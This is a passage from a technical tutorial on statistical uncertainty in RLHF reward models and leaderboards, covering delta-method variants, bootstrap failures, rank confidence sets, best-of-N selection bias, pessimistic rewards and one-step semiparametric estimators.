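ψ̂ − ψ* ≈ −S_ψ⁻¹ [(1/m) Σ s(vᵢ; ψ*, θ*) + S_θ(θ̂ − θ*)],

where S_ψ and S_θ are the derivatives of the expected value of s. The second term in the bracket is the error inherited from the first step. It disappears to first order only if S_θ = 0, meaning that small changes in θ don't move the solution of the second equation.

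Policy training fails this test, because a higher reward for a response makes the trained policy produce it more often. The log-odds between two responses under the optimal policy equal their log-odds under the reference policy plus the reward gap divided by β. With β = 0.1, a standard error of 0.182 in the gap becomes 1.82 in the log-odds, so an error of one standard error multiplies or divides the odds by about six. DPO combines reward learning and policy training in one step, but its policy is just as sensitive to errors in the gap. These errors can still have little effect on which response the policy produces. If the true gap is 2 and the reference policy produces both responses equally often, the correct log-odds are 20, and the policy picks the better response practically every time whether they are 18 or 22.

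### Policies that leave the data behind

If the preference model is correct and the comparisons are independent, Ω = A⁻¹. Write a_j for the eigenvalues of A (the curvatures of the risk) and v_j for the corresponding directions. Then

hᵀΩh = Σ_j (v_jᵀh)²/a_j.

A small difference between policies in a direction where the comparisons provided little information can add more uncertainty than a large difference in a direction where they provided plenty. If h has any component in a direction with zero curvature, the comparisons do not identify the quantity being estimated.

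Suppose we fit a reward with two features, tone and the presence of a table, to 10,000 comparisons. In 99 per cent of the comparisons, the responses differ only in tone, by one unit. In the other 1 per cent, one response contains a table and the other doesn't. All reward gaps are small, so σ′ ≈ 0.25, and the standard errors are 0.02 for the weight on tone and 0.20 for the weight on tables.

Early in training, the policy improves tone by half a unit and uses tables in one more response per hundred. Its estimated gain over the reference policy has a standard error of 0.010. Later it puts a table in every response, and the standard error rises to 0.20, even though the data and θ̂ are the same. An error in the estimated reward for tables would barely affect accuracy on held-out comparisons, because only 1 per cent of them involve tables.

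New comparisons of the current policy's responses reduce this variance. If the two responses in each of 500 extra comparisons differed only in whether they included a table, the standard error of that weight would fall from 0.20 to about 0.08.

### When the first derivative vanishes

So far the policy has been fixed. Now let π̂ be the policy that is optimal for the fitted reward, and π* the one that is optimal for the true reward. The question is how much value the developer loses by training on θ̂ instead of θ*. Substituting the formula for π* into the definition of J gives an exact identity for any policy:

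J(π*) − J(π) = β × the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*.

The divergence is smallest at π = π*, so the gradient h is zero there and the first-order rule gives a limiting variance of zero. Chen and Fang (2019), in *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy*, point out that the usual confidence interval is then a single point, which generally differs from the true value.

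The remedy is to keep one more term of the Taylor expansion. If h = 0 and M is the matrix of second derivatives of f at θ*, the second-order delta method states that

n(f(θ̂) − f(θ*)) → ½ ZᵀMZ, with Z ~ N(0, Ω).

The scaling is n instead of √n, and the limit is a weighted sum of independent chi-square variables with one degree of freedom each, where the weights are half the eigenvalues of MΩ. (A chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom, χ²_d, is the sum of d squared independent standard normal variables.) Chen and Fang build on a 2000 result by Shapiro and also cover parameters that are functions.

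A developer can have a nearly optimal policy without knowing precisely how good it is. Suppose two responses have a true reward gap of 1, the reference policy produces them equally often, β = 1, and annotators compare them n = 400 times. The policy trained on the fitted reward falls short of the optimal policy's value by 1/(2n) = 0.00125 on average, and its estimated gain over the reference policy has a standard error of 0.026. With 40,000 comparisons, the average shortfall decreases by a factor of 100, but the standard error decreases only by a factor of 10.

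The quadratic approximation requires errors in the reward gaps to be small compared with β, because the policy depends on r/β. In the example, the typical error is 0.11, which is small compared with β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same error would multiply or divide the policy's odds by three, and the approximation would be poor.

Bootstrapping does not supply the missing distribution. Chen and Fang prove that the standard bootstrap estimates the second-order limit correctly only if the second derivative is zero too, in which case there is nothing useful to estimate. Let f(δ) = δ², where δ is the difference between the rewards that two groups of annotators give a response, and suppose the groups agree, so δ = 0. If δ̂ is the estimate and δ̃ its value in a resampled dataset, the bootstrap uses

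n(δ̃² − δ̂²) = n(δ̃ − δ̂)² + 2(√n δ̂) · √n(δ̃ − δ̂).

The first term has the right distribution, but the second has no counterpart in the real error, nδ̂², and does not shrink as n grows. An interval containing the middle 95 per cent of the δ̃² values fails more obviously, because in large samples practically all of them are positive and the interval almost never contains zero. Babu's 1984 correction subtracts the second term. For the value gap, a developer can also draw Z from N(0, Ω̂) and compute the quadratic form directly.

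### PILAF's value-gap theorem

Feng and colleagues apply the second-order method to DPO in Theorem 4.3. They show that the Hessian of J at the optimum is −Σ*/β, where Σ* is the average covariance of the reward gradients among responses from π*. It follows that

n(J(π*) − J(π̂)) → (1/(2β)) ZᵀΣ*Z.

They then insert their bound on Ω for the T-PILAF sampling scheme, which is a constant times the inverse of Σ*. This inverse cancels Σ*, leaving a multiple of χ²_d as an upper bound on the gap. When d is large, this variable is unlikely to be far above its mean. For d = 100, the probability that the gap exceeds 1.5 times the bound's mean is below 1 per cent in large samples.

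From this they conclude that the value gap "asymptotically follows a chi-square distribution, irrespective of the problem instance details", including the true reward. The proof supports a weaker statement. It shows that the limit is stochastically no larger than

C(1 + ‖Z⁺Z⁻‖∞)/(2β) · χ²_d,

where C bounds the ratio of label variances under the fitted and the true reward, and Z⁺ and Z⁻ are the normalising constants of the optimistic and pessimistic variants. The limit itself is generally a weighted sum with unequal weights. Both C and Z⁺Z⁻ depend on the reward. The proof also relies on the unexplained change from π_θ to π* described earlier, and repairing that step multiplies the bound by 1/κ, which can be enormous.

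The value gap depends on the reward even in the most favourable case, where the sampling policy is already optimal, so that C = 1 and the change of policy does no harm, and Z⁺Z⁻ is the same for every prompt. The bound is then exact, and n times the value gap converges to (1 + Z⁺Z⁻)/(2β) times χ²_d. If the rewards of the policy's responses to a prompt are normal with standard deviation s, then Z⁺Z⁻ = exp(s²).

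The table gives the average value gap in units of d/(2βn). The last column is calculated for ordinary sampling, where both responses come from the same policy, assuming the reward is linear in many normally distributed features.

| Standard deviation of rewards, s | T-PILAF | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 56 | 4.2 |

The gap under T-PILAF varies by a factor of 28 between the first row and the last, where it is 13 times the gap under ordinary sampling. At s = 2, T-PILAF takes 98 per cent of its pairs from the two variants. In these pairs, the optimistic response's reward is on average 8 higher than the other response's, so annotators' choices are almost entirely predictable. The practical version of PILAF is less affected because half of its pairs come from the current policy alone, which keeps its limiting variance to at most twice that of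 ordinary sampling.

These figures undercut the claim that T-PILAF is statistically optimal whatever the reward, but they don't contradict Theorem 4.1 or the experiments, because they concern sampling error near the optimum. We also learn little from the theorem about the trained networks. With the 8 billion parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, 161,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, d/(βn) is about 500,000, while every value of J in the experiments lies between −6 and −14.

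### The best response and other kinks

Many decisions depend on f(θ), the highest reward among a fixed set of responses, measured relative to a common reference response. If one response is strictly best, f has the same gradient as that response's reward, and the ordinary delta method applies. If two responses tie for best, moving θ in a direction that changes their rewards at rates h₁ and h₂ changes f at the rate max(h₁, h₂). This rate is not a linear function of the direction, so f is not differentiable at the tie.

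A function is *directionally differentiable* if it has a rate of change f′(h) in every direction h, linear or not. The version needed here, due to Hadamard, also requires the rate to be stable when the direction itself varies slightly. Fang and Santos, extending results by Shapiro and Dümbgen, prove that this is enough for a delta method:

√n(f(θ̂) − f(θ*)) → f′(Z), with Z ~ N(0, Ω).

At a tie, the limit is the larger of two normal variables. It isn't normal, and its mean is positive.

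The bootstrap fails again, this time because it treats θ̂ as the truth, and θ̂ almost never contains an exact tie. One response leads by an amount comparable to the standard error, so the bootstrap distribution depends on the size of that accidental lead, however large the sample. Fang and Santos show more generally that when θ̂ has a normal limit, the standard bootstrap works for f(θ̂) if and only if f is fully differentiable at θ*. The standard bootstrap is therefore inconsistent whenever the limit of f(θ̂) is not normal.

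Their repair still uses the bootstrap for the distribution of θ̂, but the developer supplies a separate estimate of f′. When f is a maximum, the developer treats every response whose estimated reward is within a small threshold of the highest as tied, and takes the maximum of the resampled errors over the tied responses. The threshold must shrink with n, but more slowly than 1/√n. The developer has to choose it, and a bad choice gives poor intervals in a finite sample.

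Near-ties cause problems here, as they did for adaptive sampling. Fang and Santos therefore study whether a test keeps its error rate when the true parameter is near a tie but not exactly at it. They show that a one-sided test does so if θ̂ is regular and f′ is subadditive, meaning that f′(h + k) ≤ f′(h) + f′(k). The maximum satisfies this condition, so the method can test whether any of several new models beats an old one.

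### Ranks

A model's rank is one plus the number of models with higher scores. The rank jumps at ties, so it doesn't even have a directional derivative there. Everywhere else it is constant, so its derivative is zero and the delta method would assign it no uncertainty.

We can instead build a set of possible ranks for each model from intervals for score differences, which are smooth functions of θ. With K models, the lowest rank in model i's set is one plus the number of models whose score minus i's has an interval entirely above zero. The highest is K minus the number of models for which that interval is entirely below zero. If all the intervals simultaneously contain the true differences, every set contains the model's true rank, even when some models tie.

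This requires simultaneous coverage. To find the interval width, one draws many vectors from N(0, Ω̂), records the largest absolute standardised difference in each, and multiplies each difference's standard error by the 95th percentile of these maxima. A bootstrap can supply the draws even when scores are tied, because the maximum is taken over the errors rather than the scores. For 20 models with independent, equally precise scores, the multiplier is 3.5 instead of 1.96.

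Arena's rule of checking whether two models' 95 per cent intervals overlap is cautious for a single pair, but not for the whole table. If all 20 models were equally good, the rule would wrongly separate at least one pair in about 38 per cent of samples.

Sargent and colleagues require the joint guarantee to cover PP-Rank's rank sets, any reported orderings of pairs, and any statements that a model belongs to the top k. They also report that in an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics ranking, the rank set for the highest-ranked model ran from 1 to 29, and the sets for the top five models contained 27 ranks on average.

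### The selected reward is too high

When one response has a higher fitted reward than another, part of its lead is probably due to chance. Suppose two responses are equally good and annotators compare them 400 times, so that the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.1. The response with the higher estimate leads by 0.08 on average, although the true gap is zero. This bias shrinks only in proportion to the standard error as the number of comparisons n grows.

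The bias grows with the number of candidates, as in best-of-N sampling. Suppose the true rewards of N responses have a standard deviation of 1 and the fitted rewards contain independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. With N = 16, the selected response has an average fitted reward of 1.97 and an average true reward of 1.58. With N = 256, these averages are 3.16 and 2.53. The true reward still rises, but by less than the fitted reward.

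The winner's true reward can fall if the errors differ in size. Suppose 950 of 1,000 responses have fitted rewards without error, and the other 50 are of an unfamiliar kind whose errors have a standard deviation of 3. True rewards in both groups have the same distribution as before. The winner will almost certainly be an unfamiliar response, with a fitted reward of about 7 and a true reward of about 0.7. The best familiar response has a true reward of about 3.2. This may partly explain why best-of-N scores fell as N grew in the experiment with heterogeneous annotators.

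In practice, the errors for different responses all come from the same θ̂, so they are not independent. For a linear reward with d parameters, this limits the selection effect. Even if we search over every direction h, the error is at most √n‖Ω^(−1/2)(θ̂ − θ*)‖ standard errors. This limit is typically about √d, which is still 64 standard errors with 4,096 features.

A Kullback–Leibler penalty softens the maximum but does not remove the bias. For a linear reward, and apart from any bias in θ̂ itself, the true value of π* is about midway between the true value of π̂ and its fitted value, which is higher. In the earlier example with two responses, each gap is 0.00125, so the fitted value overstates the true value of π̂ by 0.0025. Scoring the finished policy with a reward fitted to separate comparisons removes the selection effect but increases the variance.

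### Pessimistic rewards

The pessimistic best-of-N rule described earlier, which ranks candidates by a lower confidence bound, extends to whole policies. Let V(π) be the true gain of a policy π over the reference policy, V̂(π) its estimate, and se(π) = √(hᵀΩ̂h/n) the standard error of that estimate. The pessimistic policy maximises V̂(π) − c·se(π).

Suppose c is large enough that |V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ c·se(π) for all candidate policies at once. If π̂ is the pessimistic choice and π° the best candidate, then

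V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − c·se(π̂) ≥ V̂(π°) − c·se(π°) ≥ V(π°) − 2c·se(π°).

With the penalty, the bound on the shortfall depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for linear rewards. Without the penalty, the bound also contains se(π̂), which is large when the comparisons cover the chosen policy π̂ poorly.

In the example with tables, suppose the estimated weights are 0.2 for tone and 0.25 for tables. The cautious policy has an estimated gain of 0.10, and the policy that always uses tables has an estimated gain of 0.35. With c = 1.96, the lower bounds on these gains are 0.08 and −0.04, so a pessimistic developer picks the cautious policy. If annotators really like tables that much, the developer gives up an additional gain of 0.25.

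The result depends partly on the multiplier c. A value of 1.96 covers a single policy fixed in advance. Searching over every direction in 4,096 dimensions requires a value of about 65, which would rule out almost any change. Developers can use a value in between by restricting the set of candidate policies or by tuning c on held-out judgments, though tuning gives up the guarantee.

The other is the reference point, since preference data don't identify the level of a single response's reward. If all the fitted scores are equal in the earlier example with three responses, pessimism picks whichever response serves as the reference, because its standard error is zero. A sensible reference is whatever the developer would do otherwise, such as keeping the reference policy.

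Liu and colleagues give a related reason for the usual Kullback–Leibler penalty: without it, the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. The two penalties are sometimes nearly the same. If both responses in every comparison come from the reference policy and the reward gaps are small, then for small shifts

se(π) ≤ 2√(D/n), approximately,

where D is the divergence of π from the reference policy. Limiting D therefore limits the uncertainty too. This fails for large shifts. The policy that always uses tables has a divergence of at least 5.3 in our example, which would suggest a standard error of about 0.05, but the real one is 0.20. It also fails if the comparisons come from some other policy, because the divergence contains no information about which responses annotators saw.

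A pessimistic reward depends on an accurate variance estimate. If a developer ignores that some annotators made several comparisons, for example, the penalty will be too small by the same factor as the standard errors. The penalty also doesn't account for a wrong preference model. If θ* itself undervalues what a minority of users need, more comparisons shrink the penalty without correcting that error.

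## Confidence intervals when the reward model is a neural network

The delta method assumes that θ̂ is asymptotically normal. This generally fails for a fully trained network because its Hessian is singular. A confidence interval for a win rate or a reward gap then has to be derived from the fitted function rather than the weights.

### How fast a neural reward converges

Sun and colleagues give a rate for a feedforward network trained on d fixed embedding features. Apart from logarithmic factors, their bound on the error in the fitted reward gaps shrinks like

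n^(−s/(2(s + d))), with s = (1 + α)β,

where β measures how smooth the true preference probabilities are and α is a regularity constant. This is always slower than n^(−1/2). With s = 4 and ten features, halving the error takes 128 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a parametric estimate. The bound covers the worst case, and a network may learn faster if the reward depends on only a few combinations of features.

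The theorem first bounds the error in the win probability p, then divides by p(1 − p) to get the error in the reward gap. An error of one percentage point in p corresponds to an error of 0.04 in the reward gap near a tie, but about 0.22 when the gap is 3. A developer cannot turn the rate into a confidence interval, because the constants in the bound are unknown and there is no limiting distribution.

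### Why averaging the predictions is not enough

Suppose a developer wants to know how often model A's answer beats model B's on a set of 10,000 prompts. Half of the prompts are about coding and half are casual conversation. Model A wins 80 per cent of the time on coding and 40 per cent on conversation, so its true average win rate is 60 per cent. Annotators label 10 per cent of the coding prompts and 50 per cent of the conversation prompts.

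The network is trained on few coding labels, so its predictions for coding stay close to what it learned from conversation. It predicts 70 per cent for coding and 42 per cent for conversation. The *plug-in estimate* is the average of these predictions, 56 per cent. The scatter of the predictions across prompts gives a standard error of 0.0014, so the interval runs from 55.7 to 56.3 per cent, but the true value is almost 29 standard errors from the estimate.

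A flexible model has to smooth its predictions, which reduces noise but adds bias. Tuning the model to predict well usually makes the two about equal in size at a typical prompt. Averaging over thousands of prompts then removes most of the noise but can leave the bias unchanged.

### The one-step correction

Semiparametric statistics, the study of low-dimensional targets that depend on unknown functions, corrects the plug-in estimate by adding the average of the estimated influence function.

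Let μ(x) be the probability that model A wins on prompt x, M the average of μ over prompts, and e(x) the probability that an annotator labels prompt x. To find the influence function, suppose that there are finitely many prompts and that x makes up a share p(x) of them. Labelled observations at x then make up a share p(x)e(x) of the data. Adding a tiny share ε of labelled observations at x, all with label z, has two effects:

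- It moves μ(x) by about ε(z − μ(x))/(p(x)e(x)). The average gives x a weight of p(x), so M moves by ε(z − μ(x))/e(x).
- It changes the mix of prompts, which moves M by ε(μ(x) − M).

With s = 1 for a labelled prompt and 0 otherwise, the influence function is therefore

ψ = μ(x) − M + (s/e(x))(z − μ(x)).

Adding its estimated average to the plug-in estimate gives the *one-step estimator*

M̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [μ̂(xᵢ) + (sᵢ/ê(xᵢ))(zᵢ − μ̂(xᵢ))].

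In the example, the correction averages +0.10 on coding prompts and −0.02 on conversation. Overall, it adds 0.04, which raises the estimate to the true 60 per cent. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.0106, nearly eight times the plug-in value, because it includes the noise in the 3,000 human labels.

If the fitted functions come from separate data, the remaining bias is

E[(μ̂(X) − μ(X))(1 − e(X)/ê(X))].

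The bias depends on the errors in the two functions only through their product. If the developer recorded the labelling probabilities, their error is zero and the bias disappears, however poor the network is. PP-Rank relies on the same cancellation when it corrects a judge's predictions. If the developer instead estimates the labelling probability for coding prompts as 0.11 when it is 0.10, the bias is only −0.0045, less than half a standard error.

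### What the correction needs

When both functions are unknown, the usual condition is that each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), so that their product shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and becomes negligible next to the standard error. The rate from Sun and colleagues meets this condition only if s is greater than d. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, the preference probabilities would need a smoothness β above 2,048, even with α = 1. The theory therefore does not guarantee valid confidence intervals for embeddings of that size unless the reward has some simpler structure.

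*Cross-fitting* computes the correction on data that was not used to fit the functions. The developer splits the prompts into folds, trains on all but one, computes the correction on the remaining fold, and repeats this for every fold. Without the split, a network that had memorised its training labels would have residuals of zero, so the correction would also be zero, even though such overfitting makes it most necessary.

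The method also requires *overlap*, meaning that e(x) stays above some positive minimum. If annotators labelled only 1 per cent of the coding prompts, the standard error in the example would rise to about 0.029, and with no coding labels we could not correct the network for those prompts. Finally, given the prompt, whether it gets a label must not depend on the vote. Visitors who vote only when an answer annoys them violate this condition, and collecting more data does not fix the problem.

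The derivation also shows why the method works for averages but not for a single prompt. The average weights each prompt x by its share p(x), which cancels the p(x) in the denominator. For μ(x) at one prompt, p(x) stays in the denominator, so the influence of an observation grows without limit as the prompt becomes rarer. An interval for the reward gap between two particular responses therefore needs further assumptions, such as a linear reward.

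### From win rates to leaderboard scores

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, extend the one-step estimator to rankings of K models. Annotators can choose from several categories, such as win, loss and tie. The target is

θ = E[F(μ(X))],

where μ(x) now contains the probability of every category for every pair of models on prompt x, and F is a known function that turns these probabilities into scores. The framework covers at least three kinds of score:

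- *Borda scores* are the average win rates described earlier.
- A *Bradley–Terry projection* finds the scores whose differences best fit the log-odds of all pairs by least squares. With K models, a model's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by K.
- *Rank centrality* imagines a judge who keeps moving from one model to another and prefers to move to models that beat the current one. A model's score is the share of time that the judge spends on it.

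As with PP-Rank, the target does not depend on which pairs annotators saw, because F fixes the weight of each pair. The target can differ from the score a leaderboard publishes. In the example with coding and conversation, the average of the log-odds is 0.49, while the log-odds of the average win rate is 0.41.

The general estimator multiplies each residual by the derivative of F:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [F(μ̂(xᵢ)) + Σ_a (s_{i,a}/ê_a(xᵢ)) J_a(μ̂(xᵢ))(z_{i,a} − μ̂_a(xᵢ))],

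where a runs over the ordered pairs of models and J_a is the derivative of F with respect to the probabilities for pair a. Frauen and colleagues prove that √n(θ̂ − θ) has a normal limit whose variance is the covariance of the influence function. They also prove that no regular estimator has a smaller limiting variance unless it assumes more about preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, an estimator that uses this fact can do better.

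The correction removes only the first-order effect of errors in μ̂. Borda scores are linear in the preference probabilities, so no bias from these errors remains when the labelling probabilities are known. The log-odds are nonlinear in the preference probabilities, so a bias proportional to the squared error in μ̂ remains even then. In the example, the true average log-odds is 0.49, the plug-in estimate is 0.26, and the one-step estimate averages 0.46. The remaining bias is about 0.6 standard errors, which lowers the coverage of a nominal 95 per cent interval to about 90 per cent. With 100,000 prompts and an equally inaccurate network, the bias would be two standard errors.

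### How well the intervals cover

Frauen and colleagues tested the method on simulated comparisons of three models with wins, losses and ties. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95 per cent intervals over 100 runs for 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 prompts.

| Score | Plug-in | One-step |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 17%, 20%, 15% | 94%, 95%, 97% |
| Bradley–Terry projection | 9%, 7%, 5% | 90%, 85%, 90% |
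| Rank centrality | 12%, 6%, 5% | 91%, 95%, 95% |

The one-step estimates also had at most about half the error of the plug-in estimates. The intervals for the Bradley–Terry projection seem to be somewhat too narrow. They covered the true value in 265 of 300 runs, a shortfall that is very unlikely to be chance if the runs were independent. The curvature of the log-odds may be the reason.

These experiments fitted boosted decision trees (LightGBM), not neural networks. The theorem allows any method that converges fast enough, but the experiments do not show that a fine-tuned language model does.

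In another simulation, Frauen and colleagues added a cycle to the preferences, which violates the Bradley–Terry model. The one-step projection was the most accurate estimator except when there was no cycle, in which case the estimator that assumes Bradley–Terry was. They also gave the fitted model a judge's predictions as an extra input. Better judges reduced the error and, as with PP-Rank, a poor judge does not invalidate the interval.

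They then applied the method to 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with one comparison between two of 20 models. The resulting rankings largely agreed with the published one. The plug-in intervals had almost no width, and the one-step intervals were visibly wider. Overlap is low in such data, meaning that any given pair of models has a small chance of being compared. If all 380 ordered pairs were equally likely, every vote would have a weight of 380. Nobody knows the true scores, so coverage can't be checked on these data.

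### Which labels to buy

The limiting variance depends on the labelling probabilities, so a developer can choose them to make it small. For a given budget, Frauen and colleagues show that the total variance of the scores is smallest when the probability of labelling pair a on prompt x is proportional to

√(tr(J_a V_a J_aᵀ)/c_a),

where V_a is the variance of the label, c_a is its cost, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. The probabilities also have to stay between a chosen minimum and 1. The rule needs an estimate of μ, which can come from earlier comparisons or from a judge.

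Frauen and colleagues explain that the rule assigns more labels to pairs on which people disagree and to pairs that strongly affect the scores. These two criteria can conflict. For Borda scores, J is constant, so at equal cost a near-tie should get 2.3 times as many labels as a pair that one model wins 95 per cent of the time. For the Bradley–Terry projection, J is proportional to 1/(μ(1 − μ)), which more than offsets the lopsided pair's lower label variance, so that pair should get 2.3 times as many labels as the near-tie.

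The gain over random labelling can be small. In the example with coding and conversation, spreading the 3,000 labels evenly over all prompts would reduce the standard error from about 0.0105 to 0.0084, and the optimal rule would reduce it further by less than 1 per cent. Frauen and colleagues found lower average errors with their rule for all three scores in 50 simulated runs, but the differences were small. For Borda scores, the mean squared error was 0.00130 instead of 0.00141, each with an uncertainty of about 0.0003.

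### Using a flexible model to fit a simple one

A developer may want to keep a simple reward model and use a more flexible one only to make the estimate more precise. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, do this with a modified loss. They first train an auxiliary model η that predicts preferences and need not be based on a reward. They then fit the simple model by minimising

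(1/n) Σᵢ [ℓ(zᵢ, pairᵢ; θ) − ℓ_η(pairᵢ; θ) + E_ref ℓ_η(pair; θ)].

Here ℓ_η is the expected loss on a pair under the auxiliary model's probabilities, and E_ref averages ℓ_η over fresh pairs of responses that the reference policy generates for the same prompt. If the observed responses also came from this policy, the last two terms cancel on average, so they do not change the target. They remove the part of the sampling noise that comes from which responses the policy generated.

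The choice of pairs adds noise only if the simple model is wrong. If the model is correct, the gradient averages zero for each pair, so there is no such noise to remove, and Ye and colleagues find no first-order gain. There is also no gain when the reference policy is deterministic, because it always generates the same pair.

The gain can be tiny when the model is only moderately wrong. Take the earlier population, in which half of the annotators have θ = 0.5 and the other half have θ = 3.5, and suppose the reference policy produces pairs with g = 1 and g = 3 equally often for each prompt. The average gradient is about −0.085 for one kind of pair and +0.085 for the other. Even a perfect auxiliary model would reduce B only from 0.461 to 0.454, which would reduce the standard error by less than 1 per cent.

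Ye and colleagues also show that, under additional regularity conditions, a smaller variance brings the policy's expected reward closer to the optimum. The loss in reward from using the wrong target stays the same. A Taylor expansion shows that the variance alone determines which policy has the higher expected reward only if the expected reward is flat at the target. Otherwise, the bias of the estimates matters too, because the bias and the variance both shrink at the rate 1/n. On HH-RLHF, 77 to 81 per cent of the responses from their policy beat those from the baselines, but this comparison does not test the standard errors.

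### Response times

The time an annotator takes to choose can also carry information about the reward. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) assume a drift-diffusion model, in which an annotator accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one response. Under this model, if we code the choice as +1 or −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is proportional to the reward gap.

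Decision times are most useful when choices are nearly certain. As the reward gap grows from 5 to 6, the win probability rises only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent, but under this model the average decision time falls by 16 per cent. To use these times, a developer has to estimate another unknown function, the average decision time for each pair. Sawarni and colleagues therefore construct an *orthogonal* loss, whose gradient at the target does not change to first order when the estimate of that function is slightly wrong. This makes the fitted reward less sensitive to errors in the estimate, as the one-step correction does for an average. For language models, a developer would also have to separate decision time from the time needed to read two long answers.

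### Ensembles and the bootstrap

Developers more often use measures of uncertainty that take less computation. An *ensemble* consists of several reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. Its spread measures variation from the initial weights and the order of the data, but not from drawing a different sample of comparisons. In the earlier logistic regression with 400 comparisons, every seed leads to the same θ̂, so the ensemble would have no spread, even though the true standard error is 0.091.

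Treating the ensemble's spread as a standard error assumes that seeds and samples happen to cause similar variation. Even as a measure of variation between seeds, the spread is unreliable for small ensembles. With three members and normal variation, the estimated standard deviation can easily be anywhere from a sixth of the true value to almost twice it. The spread also does not reflect mistakes that all members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduce but do not eliminate the exploitation of reward errors, because the members make similar errors.

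The bootstrap does measure sampling variation, because it refits the network to resampled comparisons. But its intervals are reliable only if the bias is small compared with the spread. In the coding example, each refit would again pull the coding predictions towards those for conversation, so the bootstrap interval would centre on about 56 per cent and understate how far the estimate is from the true value. If each refit also uses a new seed, the spread combines sampling variation with variation from the seed.

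A resampled dataset contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct comparisons, which matters for a model flexible enough to memorise them. *Can We Trust the Bootstrap in High-Dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2018) examined linear regressions in which the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of n. Resampling whole observations gave intervals that were much too wide, while resampling residuals gave ones that were too narrow. Bootstrap intervals for a large reward model could also be too wide or too narrow.

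### Laplace approximations and frozen features

A *Laplace approximation* treats the posterior as a normal distribution centred at the trained weights, with covariance equal to the inverse of the sum of the total Hessian and the prior precision. It needs only one trained network. It measures how far the weights could move while still fitting these data and agreeing with the prior, assuming that the loss is roughly quadratic and the likelihood is correct.

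In directions with no curvature, the prior alone determines the standard deviation. With n = 10,000 and a weight decay of 0.001 on the average loss, it is 0.32, and quadrupling the weight decay halves it. The reward of an unfamiliar response may depend heavily on these directions. Where the data determine the weights, the method gives approximately the inverse-Hessian variance, so it has the same problem with repeated annotators.

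Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) apply a Laplace approximation to the weights added in fine-tuning in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*. They penalise uncertain rewards and examine whether best-of-N sampling then exploits the reward model less. This is a useful test of the penalty, but it does not measure coverage. Calibration checks, which test whether, for example, responses with a predicted win probability of 80 per cent win 80 per cent of the time, do not measure coverage either, because a model can pass them without providing any standard error.

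*Last-layer inference* is the logistic regression on frozen features described at the start. It measures sampling variation in the last layer only. The classical theorem applies if the features come from pretraining, do not depend on the comparisons, and are few enough relative to the number of comparisons. The earlier simulations with heterogeneous annotators support this kind of interval, but only for three reward parameters.

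The standard error is no longer valid if the same comparisons also trained the features. As an extreme case, suppose the labels are pure noise and training picks the best of 100 independent features. A 95 per cent interval for that feature's weight excludes zero more than 99 per cent of the time. A developer can avoid this by training the features on comparisons from half of the annotators and fitting the last layer on comparisons from the other half. The interval is then valid for the weights of the best linear reward given those features, although a different split would produce different features and therefore different weights to estimate.

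### The delta method applied to the weights

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train one network on two tasks. One output learns from comparisons, and the others predict scores for attributes such as helpfulness and correctness. Their Theorem 2 uses the delta method to approximate the mean squared error of a reward as

∇r(y)ᵀ Cov(θ̂) ∇r(y) + label noise,

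where θ contains the weights of the shared network. They conclude that joint training lowers this error for both tasks.

The formula describes sampling variation and assumes that the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ has a well-defined covariance. Zhang and colleagues assume that the covariance matrices of the final features are positive definite, but this does not make the Hessian for the network's weights invertible. They also justify the assumption by saying that the number of features exceeds the intrinsic rank of the data, which would instead make the feature covariance singular.

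Joint training can reduce variance but increase error if the two tasks have different targets. Suppose both tasks share one weight, and the comparisons carry information of 100 about it while the attribute scores carry 300. Joint training reduces the variance from 0.01 to 0.0025. But if the best weight for the attribute scores is 0.2 higher, the joint estimate is biased by 0.15, and its mean squared error for the comparison task rises from 0.01 to 0.025.

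Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy in their experiments but do not test the variance formula or the coverage of any interval. With 400,000 comparisons, the jointly trained model scored 72.8 on RewardBench, compared with 68.2 for a single reward model and 71.0 for an ensemble of three. The joint model also learned from 240,000 responses with attribute scores, so the gain may come from the extra data.

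A developer could test coverage directly with the kind of simulation suggested earlier for linear rewards, repeating the whole training procedure many times on labels simulated from a known reward. With 200 repetitions, the estimated coverage would be accurate to about three percentage points. This is feasible for small networks on fixed embeddings, since Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 reward-modelling experiments for a single paper. For a network with billions of trainable weights, 200 training runs would take far more compute, and bootstrap intervals would multiply the number of runs by the number of refits per interval.
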